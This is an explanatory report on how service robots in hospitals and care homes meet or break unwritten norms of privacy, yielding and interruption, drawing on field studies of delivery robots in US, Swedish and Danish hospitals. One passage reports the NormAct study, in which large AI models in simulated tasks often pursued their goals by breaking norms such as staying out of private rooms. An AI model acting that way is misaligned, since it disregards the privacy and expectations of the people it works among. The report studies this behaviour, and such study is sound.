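# Social norm compliance for service robots working in hospitals and care homes

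## What unwritten norms are and why a safe robot can still break them

Service robots do useful work for people outside industrial production. In hospitals and care homes, they carry medicines and linen, disinfect rooms, keep residents company and bring a screen to the bedside for video calls with doctors or relatives. These places run largely on rules that nobody has fully written down, such as who gives way in a corridor, when it is acceptable to interrupt a nurse, and which conversations a visitor should pretend not to hear. New staff learn these rules by watching colleagues and sometimes by annoying them, but a robot arrives without this knowledge.

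Suppose a delivery robot is carrying antibiotics down a ward corridor, with a linen cage against one wall and a visitor's chair against the other. Two nurses are running a bed towards the operating theatre. The robot senses the bed approaching and stops, as its safety system should make it do, but it blocks the only gap, so the nurses have to stop too. One of them drags the chair away, and the bed squeezes past half a minute later. The robot has touched nobody, but a porter with the same load would have backed into a doorway before the bed came round the corner, and anyone who works on that corridor would have expected the porter to do so.

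The scene is invented, but studies report similar details. In *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* (2026), a co-design study of healthcare robots, participants described emergency-department aisles so narrowed by trolleys along the walls that nurses walk sideways. One participant, an artist, said they instantly disliked a campus robot that blocked a narrow pavement, because the only way round it was over the grass. *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024) describes a closer case, in which a robot met a person coming the other way in a simulated, cluttered clinical corridor. Its software used human-aware navigation, which considers people's comfort and intentions as well as avoiding collisions. The robot avoided the collision safely, but the researchers still judged it not proactive or anticipative enough.

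### Norms, safety requirements, laws and preferences

A social norm is a shared, usually unwritten expectation about how to behave in a situation, which people enforce more through approval and annoyance than through law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011, revised 2023) describes a stricter definition by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in which a person follows a norm only if they believe that others in the situation follow it and that others think people ought to. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is therefore a habit, not a norm, however many people do it, because nobody's brushing depends on whether others brush.

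A linen robot has no such beliefs and no wish to fit in, so strictly speaking it cannot comply with a norm. It can only behave as the people around it expect, which is the kind of compliance that matters in a hospital. This applies even to robots that don't socialise. *The Social Co-Robotics Problem Space* (Riek, 2013) gives the example of a robot that empties the dishwasher. It may never interact with anyone socially, but it works among people, and their expectations constrain what it may do. A norm violation is behaviour that breaks such an expectation, whether or not anyone is physically harmed.

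*Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and tells manufacturers how to remove hazards or reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Its scope is "limited primarily to human safety". It touches on social matters in clauses on noise, mental stress, data privacy and the use of lifts, but a robot can avoid causing harm and still fail to give way to someone on a more urgent errand. The final text is now in ISO's approval phase and is meant to replace the 2014 edition. It excludes driverless industrial trucks, which are covered by a separate standard, ISO 3691-4. According to Control Engineering's *Ensuring AGV safety with standards compliance*, that standard covers the detection of people, speed control and braking. It may apply to some of the tugs that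 haul hospital linen.

*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino et al., 2023) lists eight principles. It treats safety as the minimum, and lists politeness, proactivity and compliance with social norms separately. A robot can optimise seven of the eight on the way to its destination. The eighth, context, determines how much each of the others matters at a given moment. In the paper's hospital example, a crash-cart robot is bringing an emergency drug to a doctor, so getting there matters more than politeness. By these principles, the robot in the corridor was safe but not proactive, and it could not tell that the context had changed.

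Laws and norms overlap less neatly, because how far a norm is unwritten is a matter of degree. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) draws on English regulations that require care providers to treat people in a way that ensures their privacy, autonomy and independence. The law states the principle and mostly leaves the specific behaviour to custom. But inspectors of US nursing homes cite particular kinds of bad manners under a heading called F550. *Resident's Rights* gives examples, such as staff standing beside a resident while helping them eat, being short or rude, and leaving doors and curtains open during care. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency responsible, changed the inspection procedures for F550 in its *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix PP* (2025).

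A personal preference belongs to one person, who can change it at will. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) describes a robot that respects the ethical preferences users enter through an app but always obeys laws and regulations. The corridor norm doesn't clearly fit either category, because no law requires a linen robot to back into a doorway, and no single user could waive the expectation that it should.

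### Privacy, dignity, yielding and interruption

Privacy is one of the four norms that bear most directly on robots in hospitals and care homes. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) distinguishes three forms of privacy, based on interviews in a nursing home. Informational privacy is control over what others know about a person. A hospital robot breaches it by showing a patient's name beside the name of a drug in a lift full of visitors. A care-home robot breaches it by chatting about a resident's family or health in the hallway, where one caregiver said only trivial topics belong. Physical privacy is control over who can reach one's body or room. A robot breaches it by rolling past a drawn curtain on a ward or entering a resident's bedroom without knocking. Social privacy is control over whom one has contact with. A robot breaches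 it by bringing a video call to the bedside of a patient who has asked for no visitors, and a companion robot does so by visiting a resident every day who would rather be alone.

Dignity means being treated as a person of standing and not as an object, a task or a child. A patient waiting on a trolley in a hospital corridor loses some dignity when a robot refers to them as an obstacle blocking its way. Townsend and colleagues give simple examples of respecting dignity in care, such as addressing professors and rabbis by their titles and letting people who like making their own tea make it.

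Yielding is giving way to another person or vehicle in a corridor, doorway or lift. *Equanimity in HRI* (2026), a paper on unobtrusive robots, gives the example that a robot should let people out of a lift before it goes in. This holds in any hospital, although the paper warns that such rules vary between cultures. In a care home, the robot may have to yield to a resident with a walking frame who needs the handrail and cannot step aside.

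An interruption is a demand on someone's attention that breaks off what they are doing. A hospital robot might interrupt a nurse who is counting out tablets by announcing a delivery, and a care home robot might offer a quiz to a resident who is on the phone to her daughter. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of everyday situations for robots, includes a household example in which the robot has to ask someone about tea, finds them on a work call, and should wait at the door until the call ends.

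These norms often conflict. Two other *LUDIUS* house rules require the robot to knock and get permission before entering a closed private room, and forbid the use of speakers between ten at night and seven in the morning. Both are sensible, but at three in the morning, knocking would wake a sleeping resident, and not knocking would mean entering her room without permission. Addressing a resident by full name and title in a crowded lounge is respectful, but it also tells everyone there who she is. The conflict is less obvious in the human-aware navigation study's corridor test, where doors were left open along one side so that the robot could pull into a room and let a person pass. In the uncluttered version, the robot did not use them. On a real ward, it would have failed to make way properly for the person in the corridor, but staying out of the rooms would quite possibly have been considerate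 to the patients inside.

### The robots and the people they meet

Delivery robots are wheeled cabinets or tugs that carry medicines, samples, meals and linen. Many steer by lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding surfaces. Lidar works by day and night, but Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, point out that it lacks semantic detail, which other sensors must supply. A lidar scan of a bed does not show who is lying there or how ill they are. These robots meet nearly everyone, including the staff who load and unload them, porters with other loads, patients on trolleys, and visitors who have never seen one. Most of these people are bystanders, who are affected by the robot but do not use it.

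Disinfection robots typically carry ultraviolet lamps into a room and irradiate its surfaces. The light can injure skin and eyes, so the room has to be empty, and the most important sensors are those that detect a person inside or at the door. The robots regularly encounter cleaning staff and people waiting to use the room. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues class delivery and disinfection robots together, describing them as having limited interactions with patients and posing minimal safety risks. That seems a fair judgement about safety, but it leaves out the robots' interactions with everyone else.

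Companion robots come much closer. They include Paro, a robotic seal, and Pepper, a child-sized humanoid that talks. They use microphones, cameras and touch sensors, and they interact with residents, carers, relatives and roommates. A microphone meant to pick up one resident also picks up their roommate, who may not have agreed to this.

A telepresence robot is a mobile video screen through which a remote person sees, speaks and sometimes moves around. The camera and microphone are essential to its purpose. Responsibility for breaking a norm is divided, because the remote person chooses the words while the robot determines their volume and how much of the room is visible. People at the bedside usually cannot tell who else is listening remotely.

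Unwritten norms are harder to follow in care-home corridors. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues describe walkers, wheelchairs, hoists and oxygen stands that are often moved, and evacuation requirements that restrict where a larger robot may wait, turn or dock. Both can leave a robot without room to yield.

### Rules, learning and people

There are three ways to make sure a norm is followed. Engineers can write it into the robot as a rule, as SLEEC rules do for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. The robot can learn it from data or from people's feedback, as in work on navigation for emergency departments. Or the facility can leave it to people, through marked lanes, training and staff policy. For the blocked bed, the three options might be a rule to clear the corridor whenever an emergency call goes out, a system trained to recognise when staff are rushing a bed through,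 or a ban on robots in that corridor during theatre hours.

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three large AI models on 550 simulated everyday tasks, each of which could be completed in an acceptable or an unacceptable way. When the norm was not stated, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and followed the norm in 24.7%. On tasks that required staying out of a private room, they complied 0.7% of the time. Stating the norm raised compliance to 71.3% on those tasks and to 63.8% across all tasks.

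Stating the rule therefore helps a great deal, but the models still fail in about a third of trials. They failed to recognise the norm in only 12.5% of trials with the rule stated, down from 47.3% without any guidance. More often, in 21.9% of trials, they pursued either the goal or the norm at the expense of the other. One of the models, Gemini 3 Pro, was also tested with other kinds of help in place of the rule. Giving it general norms from a large database raised its compliance only from 21.6% to 24.5%, while a plain description of the relevant objects and their positions raised it to 67.1%. Without the rule, then, the model failed mostly because it did not notice that a norm applied. A small model that Zhao and colleagues trained to pick out such cues from the image raised compliance to 50.2%. All these tests used synthetic scenes, without sensor noise or long-term interaction with people,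 so the percentages should not be applied to a ward, though the difficulty of noticing an unstated norm may well occur there too. Riek had already argued that the space of social norms is infinite, since the same scream means one thing in an empty house and another at a sports match, and no list of rules will cover every such case.

If staff handle the norms, the robot doesn't have to recognise when they apply, because a porter can see that a bed is being moved urgently. But this takes staff time. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) notes that a robot can complete its transport mission without reducing anyone's workload if staff must still load it, receive the goods, let it through doors and recover it when it gets stuck. Policy also has limited influence over what people expect. A manager can repaint a lane in an afternoon, but the Stanford Encyclopedia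 of Philosophy reports the view that nobody can simply change a social norm on purpose, as they can a law or an institutional rule.

### What each kind of evidence can support

An ethnographer spends weeks or months in a working facility, watching what people do and asking them about it. Since a norm consists of both conduct and expectation, ethnography is arguably the best method for showing that a norm exists and that a robot broke it. Ethnographers can also spot workarounds, the things staff do to get their work done despite a robot. However, they see only a few corridors, and nobody can rerun the encounters.

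Interviews are the best source on what residents would mind, but what people say they want is a less reliable guide to norms than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews many studies in which people's stated attitudes did not match their conduct. In one, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. People can misjudge the expectations they are supposed to share. When a robot has not yet started work, as in the nursing home that Zhong and Schmiedel visited, the people interviewed also have to imagine the robot.

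A controlled trial compares people with and without the robot and can support a causal claim about whatever it measures. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues cite pooled evidence that Paro can reduce agitation in dementia care when sessions are structured. But an agitation scale doesn't measure whether staff or the robot treated residents like children while the residents grew calmer. Familiarity with robots also distorts results. Researchers told Francis and colleagues that the handlers who look after a robot every day forgive its errors most readily, followed by roboticists and then newcomers.

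*Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments* (2025) compared speech with blinking lights on a crash-cart robot, with the aim of interrupting patient care as little as possible. Despite the paper's title, the sessions were medical simulation training. In this report, field deployment means use in a working facility, so the study counts as a realistic simulation.

In a computer simulation, researchers can repeat one corridor encounter a thousand times and switch off parts of the software in turn, which they would not be allowed to do on a real ward. The simulation shows what an algorithm does under stated assumptions. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* warns that such models can overstate a robot's autonomy when the mission depends on staff or shared facilities, and hospital deliveries usually depend on both.

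Incident reports show that something happened at least once in a real building, and some describe in detail events that no ethics committee would let a researcher stage. They cannot show how often such events happen, because nobody counts the uneventful encounters and people tend to file reports when someone is hurt or nearly hurt. The nurse who dragged the chair aside, for example, would probably not have filed one.

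## A delivery robot on two hospital wards: when an interruption is acceptable

Annoyance with a robot seldom reaches an incident report, but a researcher who spends time on the wards can record it. Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) did this for *Robots in organizations* at a hospital that was using an autonomous delivery robot. They wanted to know how a hospital's organisation affects the way its staff respond to such a robot. According to *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care*, a review of 47 publications by Ohneberg, Stöbich and colleagues (2023), they analysed their ethnographic material by grounded theory, which means building an explanation from field data instead of starting with a hypothesis.

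The robot was a Tug, a box-like machine made by Aethon. It carried drugs or linen through corridors and lifts by itself, and announced aloud when it had reached a ward. Somebody then had to come and load or unload it.

Its reception differed sharply between units. On post-partum units, where mothers recover after giving birth, staff fitted the robot into their routines and their social life. On medical units it disrupted the work, and staff resisted it. Scienceline's *Artificial (emotional) intelligence* (2013) reports Forlizzi's observation that caregivers on a cancer ward kicked the robot and cursed at it, while the maternity ward decorated it and sang to it. In *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a short press account of the study, one postnatal worker calls the Tug "my buddy". Some oncology staff admitted to kicking it, and more admitted to having considered it. (Porters in a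 Danish hospital basement were hostile to their robots too.)

Accounts of the study disagree about which wards these were. Mutlu and Forlizzi's abstract compares medical units with post-partum units, while the press accounts describe an oncology ward, and Ohneberg and colleagues an acute internal medicine ward. Oncology was presumably one of several medical units, in which case the comparison covers more than two wards and the most vivid stories may come from only one of them. Readers who are told it was a cancer ward may conclude that distress made the staff short-tempered, and Forlizzi did think they were projecting the stress of their surroundings onto the robot, but readers who are told it was a medical unit may think instead of heavier traffic and more urgent work. Some later citations leave out the units that welcomed the robot. *Adapting a General Purpose Social Robot for Paediatric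 Rehabilitation through In-situ Design* (2017), for example, mentions only that hospital staff rejected the delivery robots for interrupting more important tasks.

### Six steps of an interruption

A delivery interrupts someone in six steps. The robot arrives, announces itself, needs somebody to respond, waits, repeats the announcement if nobody comes, and leaves the person to go back to what they were doing. A porter with the same load makes a small judgement at each step, mostly without thinking about it, whereas the Tug behaved the same way every time.

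The Tug came at bad times for the medical units. *A robot as a co-worker?* (Boinot, 2010), a brief summary of the study, reports that the robot worked to fixed hours, while oncology staff often had to drop a task to take a patient to the operating room. The Tug therefore arrived on schedule even when the ward was in the middle of a crisis. Its driving also offended one interviewee, who always stood aside for patients, while the robot "just barrels right on".

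The announcement caused the most trouble, because the robot could not tell whether it was a good moment to speak. One member of the nursing staff recalled swearing at it and asking, "Can't you see I'm on the phone?" A porter would have seen the phone and put the box down quietly, or caught the nurse's eye and pointed. The wording of an announcement can also annoy people. *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?*, a review of 40 studies of hospital robots, found ten that reported problems with functions or design, including noise and phrases that were too short and direct.

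The robot also needed someone to respond, and everyone within earshot hears a spoken announcement, including people who cannot help. Boinot notes that if nobody was there to load the linen, the job did not get done. A porter would have looked for someone who was free, or loaded the linen alone.

The robot's waiting was a problem on both kinds of unit. Ohneberg and colleagues report that staff objected when it stopped in a corridor for several minutes, because they feared it would be in the way in an emergency. Even on the postnatal units, people could be fond of the robot and still think it was standing in the wrong place.

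Repeated announcements turned irritation into threats. The nurse on the phone had heard the announcement, and threatened to kick the robot in its camera if it made the announcement once more. The Tug could detect only that she had not come, so it could not distinguish a nurse who was busy from one who had not heard. A "remind later" rule would at least have let her postpone the message.

The nurse had to do the last step, going back to her earlier task, without help. The robot had no record of what she had been doing, so it could not help her resume it.

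### Did the postnatal units simply gain more?

Mutlu and Forlizzi trace the robot's different receptions to the patients, because different patients give a unit different work, goals, relationships and uses of space. Medical staff had little tolerance for interruptions because they were already juggling urgent tasks, whereas postnatal staff faced fewer crises. The nurses on the medical side also had a particular bond with their very ill patients, according to Ohneberg and colleagues, and in a noisy and stressful place they resented giving attention to a machine. The medical units had more traffic, and objects left in the robot's path led to collisions with staff, patients or visitors. Such incidents were rarer on the postnatal side.

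Mutlu says in the press account that the robot's default social behaviour, which was the same on every ward, happened to suit the relaxed postnatal ward, while staff on a busier ward found it demanding and attention-seeking.

A simpler explanation is that the postnatal units benefited more from the robot. Mutlu and Forlizzi partly accept this, since they list a mismatch between perceived burdens and benefits among the reasons medical staff resisted. Boinot shows how such a mismatch could arise. On the postnatal unit, a maintenance worker who did not have to move patients was always there to load the linen. On oncology, the person needed for loading might be taking a patient to the operating room, so a delivery that would help the postnatal unit could be an extra chore.

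Evidence from intensive care supports the same conclusion. Ohneberg and colleagues describe a study by Summerfield and colleagues (2011) in which a medication robot shifted additional tasks onto nurses, and its technical failures caused further delays and extra deliveries. The nurses became less willing to accept the robot. The extra work and breakdowns are enough to explain this without invoking social norms.

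They do not explain all the criticism of the Tug, though. Interviewees felt "disrespected", and one complained that the robot "doesn't have the manners we teach our children". People get annoyed with a slow lift, but they rarely feel insulted by it. The complaints about the phone call and about barrelling past are about how the robot behaved during a delivery, and people would presumably have made them even if each delivery had saved the ward ten minutes.

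The two explanations are also hard to separate because interruptions are a drawback of the deliveries themselves, and they are more disruptive on a busy unit. A proper test would measure how much time each unit gained and then change only the robot's social behavior, for instance by silencing the announcements on oncology while deliveries continued as before. Counting trips would not be enough to measure the time gained. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* points out that an automated trip does not necessarily give a nurse a continuous stretch of time for clinical work, and recommends judging the benefit by scheduled work and by when the freed time falls.

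In Mutlu and Forlizzi's hospital, the patients, staffing, clutter and benefits all differed between units, so I am cautious about the effect of any one factor. Still, unequal benefits probably explain much of the reluctance to use the robot, and the robot's behavior probably explains why people took it personally. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist* (2010), Aethon was using the findings to improve the robot's design.

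### A Swedish ward gets used to a robot

Staff can also change their minds. In *Hospital robot at work*, Ljungblad, Kotrbova and colleagues (2012) studied RobCab, a transport robot that carried blood samples on an orthopaedic ward in a small Swedish hospital. According to Scienceline, the nurses met the robot during a coffee break in 2011 and signed their consent forms while it was on its first errand, from which it returned with a box of chocolates.

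The chocolates did not win over the nurses, who, as Ljungblad recalls, at first saw RobCab as an alien piece of equipment that was likely to get in their way. Later they found it competent and professional, if awkward, and one nurse nicknamed it Kermit.

Part of the improvement came from the people around the robot. RobCab had sensors that detected someone in its path, but it reacted slowly, and Ljungblad says people were unsure whether it would move. This caused some traffic jams, and people then worked around the problem by keeping well clear of the robot. An observer who arrived late in the trial would have seen smooth traffic and might have thought the robot was yielding, when mostly people were yielding to it, on a ward where some patients had just had surgery.

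Scienceline reports that the nurses had more time for individual care once they no longer had to carry samples, and that the robot mostly left them alone. Either could have changed their opinion, so this trial also leaves the argument about benefits and manners unsettled. Still, the change suggests that a hospital should not judge a robot's reception by its first few days.

### Picking up the task again

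*Robot, Uninterrupted* (Matsumoto, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023), a study from the University of California, San Diego, is about returning to an interrupted task. It cites earlier research in which emergency department staff were interrupted as often as once every six minutes. Interruptions there raise the risk of error, but they also keep information moving, so a department could not just abolish them. In this study, other people interrupted a doctor who was using the robot as a tool.

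The robot was a Stretch, a wheeled machine with a camera, an arm and a gripper. The researchers first interviewed two emergency physicians, then filmed an experimenter driving the robot around a medical simulation centre and using it on a patient simulator. They laid a control panel over the footage, so clicking a button changed the picture as if the robot had moved. Twelve emergency physicians, eleven of them men, used this online mock-up, not a live robot, to perform an ultrasound scan. Their experience in medicine ranged from one year to more than twenty.

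Three interruptions came in random order: one as the physicians interviewed the patient, one as they picked up the ultrasound probe, and one as they were about to scan. An experimenter playing a colleague explained each interruption. The physicians could ignore it or deal with it. If they dealt with it, they chose whether the robot should carry on with the task, answer the patient's simple questions, forward the questions to them, or do nothing.

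| Interruption | What was at stake | Physicians who took it |
|---|---|---|
| A stable patient was ready to go home | A free bed | 3 of 12 |
| An orthopaedic consultant rang about a leg fracture | The consultant would be unavailable for the next two hours | 12 of 12 |
| A patient's blood pressure had suddenly dropped | Possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | 11 of 12 |

Every physician took the consultant's call about the patient with the fracture, who was not especially ill, because missing it would have delayed that patient's care for hours. Whether an interruption is acceptable therefore depends partly on how urgently ill the patient is, which clinicians call acuity, and partly on the consequences of waiting. The physicians were also less willing to stop when they were sterile or carrying out a procedure, or when they had already broken off once from the same patient.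 By these standards, a routine linen delivery is about the weakest reason to interrupt anyone, because delaying it does almost no harm.

When the physicians came back, a message on the screen showed them what they had been doing and what the robot had done in the meantime. Most liked this. One said such cues were "invaluable in reducing your spin up time", because they saved retracing a train of thought. Others expected to need them only after a long absence, and one physician dismissed the message unread and warned that it would have to be short and well organised. Of the nine who left during the patient interview, eight had the robot continue with a standard set of questions, so the interview would have progressed by the time they returned.

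These are opinions about a mock-up. Matsumoto and colleagues did not measure whether the reminders reduced errors or helped people return to work faster, and they have yet to carry out their planned test of the behaviour on a physical robot. They also asked only physicians, although nurses were the ones who had to put up with the Tug. Some participants thought the reminders' benefits could be lost. One thought that forwarded questions would break up the work more. Another expected to break off from patients more often if the next task were only a click away, which would create more interruptions than the system was meant to manage.

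### What a robot would have to sense

To choose a good moment to interrupt, a delivery robot would first need a delivery deadline for its load. This doesn't require a sensor, because the pharmacy can enter the deadline when it loads the drugs. The robot can then treat an urgent antibiotic differently from next week's linen.

The robot would also have to recognise what the person in front of it is doing. A camera can detect a phone held to an ear, and a microphone can detect a conversation, though using them reduces patients' privacy somewhat. Matsumoto and colleagues cite several research projects on models that predict whether a person is interruptible. But a nurse standing still at a drugs trolley may be free, or she may be working out a dose in her head, which is a much worse time to speak to her. The robot also can't tell just by looking at her that three other people have interrupted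 her in the past quarter of an hour. It could learn some of this from staff rosters, call systems and its own log of earlier deliveries, if the hospital connected them.

After the announcement, the robot would need a sign that someone had received the message. A button press, a raised hand or a nod would do, as long as the robot could detect it and then stay quiet.

Matsumoto and colleagues argue that a robot acting alone in an emergency department would need an understanding of the situation, social awareness and medical knowledge, each of which is difficult to build even for calmer places. The robot might also fail to recognise that a situation was new to it, which was already the weak point in the *NormAct* simulations. Checking with a member of staff when it is unsure is the obvious safeguard, but doing so would also interrupt them.

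Hospitals can avoid some of this by giving robots less reason to interrupt. Georgadarellis, Benjamin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating nursing work systems and identifying barriers for robotic technology integration*, observed nurses at work and concluded that robots currently suit auxiliary and background roles best. One of the San Diego physicians proposed that a robot collect several messages and pass on a summary at a suitable time, which would feel more like an update. For a delivery robot, this could mean parking out of the way and sending one silent message covering everything on board. Linen can wait there until somebody is free, but a robot carrying an urgent antibiotic still has to find the right person and interrupt them.

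## Transport robots in a Danish hospital basement: who gives way

A robot can park out of the way only if the building has room for it, and the basement of one medium-sized Danish hospital had very little. The hospital installed robots there in 2016 so that kitchen staff would not have to push heavy carts of cutlery and dishes. *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals* (Tornbjerg and Kanstrup, 2021) reports on fieldwork from May 2020. The fieldwork included 26 interviews, 16 of them with kitchen staff, as well as guided tours of the kitchen's routines and observation of two robots at work.

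Tornbjerg later included the same fieldwork in her dissertation, *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration at Work* (Tornbjerg Eriksen, 2023), where she identifies the hospital as Sønderborg and concedes that she may have ended up with interviewees who had some anger to express. The kitchen staff called the two robots Prop and Berta, after a man and a cow in a Danish children's book. Each robot found a cart by its QR code, hooked onto it and towed it away.

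### Two lanes and a vehicle that fitted neither

The hospital had divided the narrow corridors into two lanes, one for pedestrians and cyclists and one for heavy traffic, such as the porters' trucks. Nobody had formally assigned the robots to either lane, and the people interviewed did not know which one the robots belonged in.

Neither lane was clearly right for the robot. It was slow, but when towing a cart it took up as much room as a vehicle. In the truck lane it would have held up the porters, and in the other lane it would have pushed pedestrians and cyclists out towards the trucks. A person pulling the same cart would have had the same difficulty, but could have handled each encounter as it came by hurrying, moving aside or waving someone past.

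The hospital and the robots' developers tried to solve the problem by marking lanes on the floor at the junctions to show people which way the robots would go. The lanes were labelled "MiR", the robots' product name. Staff then expected the robots to stay in these lanes, but the robots often didn't. A truck, a cyclist or a box on the floor could make a robot steer out of its lane, and it frequently ended up in the middle of the corridor. It also kept a safety distance from people and needed a wide turning circle.

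The markings showed people where to expect a robot but did not keep the lane clear, so the robot could not travel as the markings indicated. They may even have made things worse, since Tornbjerg and Kanstrup found that the preparations raised staff's hopes without helping the robots. Staff kept leaving boxes and containers in the corridors, unaware that this mattered. A robot that could not get round a box would stop until the box was gone, and might stand there until its battery ran down.

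The hospital had not run a pilot, which might have exposed these problems before the final installation. It did have some experience of robots. According to *Danish hospital first in Europe with TUG logistics robot* (Heller, 2012), Sygehus Sønderjylland, the organisation that runs the hospital, was the first in Europe to use the Tug. But that robot first carried blood samples from the emergency department to the laboratory, which is a different task from towing carts among trucks.

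### How stopping blocks a corridor

The kitchen's deputy manager called fetching a cart a simple job and described it in seven steps. Tornbjerg Eriksen followed a robot through the job and counted 28 steps, many of which were encounters with other traffic.

The robot moved slowly out through a narrow door frame with its lights flashing and its warning sounding. It stopped when a porter came too close. Later, a healthcare professional pulled out in front of it, and it stopped again, repeating "Please step back!" A kitchen worker then arrived with a cart of hot meals for patients and could not get past because the robot was in the middle of the corridor. She and the healthcare professional waited about five minutes for it to move. The robot then hooked up its cart, blocked the corridor again with a wide turn, and headed back with an angry porter stuck behind it in a truck.

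Each of these stops follows from a safety rule that halts the robot where it is when its sensors detect a person or an object close by, since moving might hurt someone. The robot sounds its warning, scans its surroundings, recalibrates, and drives on once it has a clear path. It doesn't move out of the other person's way while it waits. People can walk round it in a wide hall but not in a narrow corridor, where someone with a meal cart behind them cannot easily step back either. The people waiting to pass may themselves be the obstacle that keeps the robot still. The rule prevents collisions, but it also leaves the corridor blocked, probably most often when the corridor is busiest.

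To yield, a robot has to stop in the right place, and early enough for the other person to keep moving. In another encounter, Prop crossed the corridor to make room for another robot, Berta, which was coming round a corner. A porter drove up fast in a truck, braked just in time and reversed to let Prop finish crossing. But Prop's sensors had detected the truck just before it backed away, so Prop stopped partway across and repeated its warning for five minutes, blocking the porter's way.

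Zhou, Hunt and Bode (2026), in *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, tested how people react to different ways of making room. They asked 56 people to escape from a virtual hotel after a fire alarm, along a corridor 2.2 metres wide with four robots in it. For half the participants, the corridor had niches in the walls. In different trials the robots pulled aside (into the niches if there were any), moved along the edge, froze, or took the shortest path down the middle. Participants ranked the four behaviours from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Pulling aside came first, with an average rank of 1.29, followed by moving along the edge at 2.25, freezing at 2.91 and the shortest path at 3.55.

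When the robots moved along the edge and ignored the niches, people felt more delayed, even though nothing had obstructed them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that when there is an obvious place to pull in, people expect the robot to use it. The participants were young adults from two universities playing a game, so their rankings may not match those of a porter driving a truck. Still, they preferred a robot that got out of the way to one that only stopped, and they would presumably have liked it even less if the robot stopped in mid-corridor, as the Danish robots did.

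### Why caution looked like rudeness

Nobody can tell by looking at a stopped robot whether it is scanning, waiting for another robot or broken. The kitchen's tablet showed where the robots were, but not what they were doing. Only two of the 16 kitchen staff knew about several of the things that happened to a robot on its rounds.

Tornbjerg and Kanstrup found that staff did not consider that the robots were stopping to avoid harming anyone. Staff had expected the robots to adjust to their pace, so a robot standing still looked either faulty or inconsiderate. The warning probably did not help, because it told people to step back when they thought the robot should move. Standing in the way became a running joke among staff. When two kitchen workers got in each other's way at a lift, one laughed and said, "Even though I'm not a robot, I can easily pretend to be one".

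Kitchen staff who met a stopped robot knew what to do and gave it time to recalibrate, whereas porters were the most likely to get irritated. Tornbjerg Eriksen recommends teaching staff why the robots behave as they do. This would make the stops less insulting, but porters who understood the safety rule would still have had to wait five minutes.

### Who benefited and who bore the cost

The managers hoped the robots would relieve kitchen staff of heavy pushing and save time, and this partly happened. Older kitchen staff, who mostly worked the morning shift, used the robots a lot because the carts were heavy. Younger colleagues often found it quicker to fetch the carts themselves. When a robot broke down, somebody had to find it and steer it back with a joystick or a phone, or call the supplier. By the time of the fieldwork, eight of the 16 kitchen staff had gone back to doing the robots'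 tasks themselves because they felt the robots were unreliable.

The robots delayed the porters without benefiting them. One porter complained of having to move several metres so that a robot could get round a corner, and another of having to move slowly behind one. Staff who did not benefit from the robots were the most likely to be frustrated by them, which Tornbjerg Eriksen calls the benefit factor. Others could be quite relaxed. One employee who waited while a robot was stuck in a doorway for no obvious reason found it a bit funny.

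A kitchen worker suggested that the porters had another grievance: they used to move the food trolleys themselves and saw the robots as a threat to their profession. Writing for Aalborg University, Togeby (2024) notes in *Robots in Hospitals May Create More Work for Staff* that robots in Danish hospitals have taken over work from porters. But the porters themselves complained to Tornbjerg Eriksen about space, noise and speed. They may have had both motives, and a porter might find it easier to admit to these practical complaints than to worry about the profession.

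Some porters switched the robots off, locked them in rooms, poured food into them or put things where the robots were supposed to leave their carts. The dissertation also mentions kicking and urination, but the more lurid details need some caution because Tornbjerg Eriksen heard these "war stories" from kitchen staff, who blamed the porters for many of the robots' failures. The porters' hostility is well attested, since several expressed it to her directly.

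Showing annoyance changes behaviour only if the offender minds it. A new porter who kept parking in the middle of the corridor would soon hear complaints and stop. Swearing at the robot Prop had no such effect, which may be partly why some porters resorted to sabotage. The kitchen manager tried to extend ordinary courtesy to the robots, asking porters to speak nicely to Berta because she could get upset, but this did not solve the lack of space in the corridor. Sabotage also hindered the porters, because a robot that met a deliberately placed obstacle would stop and block the corridor while it calculated another route.

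### Two more Danish hospitals

Tornbjerg Eriksen also studied hospitals in Aabenraa and Odense. Aabenraa belongs to the same organisation as Sønderborg, while Odense University Hospital is separate.

| | Sønderborg | Aabenraa | Odense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Two, towing kitchen carts | Eight, carrying kitchen goods and dishes | Two, carrying laboratory samples |
| Where they drove | Narrow basement corridors | Basement, kitchen and wards | Wide corridors on the ground and first floors |
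| Who dealt with faults | Whichever kitchen staff were there | A technician with other duties | A technical manager responsible for the robots |
| How staff commonly saw a stopped robot | In the way | Broken | Polite |

The pattern at Aabenraa was largely the same as at Sønderborg. The software allowed only one robot at a time into certain zones, so the others queued outside. Staff mistook the queue for a breakdown and called the technician, who said that the problem often solved itself after ten minutes. Porters commonly pressed the emergency stop button, partly to keep the robots from occupying the lifts. If the robots got stuck with dirty dishes during the day, one evening worker could be left with nearly the whole day's washing-up.

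The evidence from Aabenraa is more limited, however. Tornbjerg Eriksen carried out 15 interviews, only two of them with porters, and visited during building work and the summer holidays. Most of the robots were in their docks, so she had little chance to watch the behaviour that people described.

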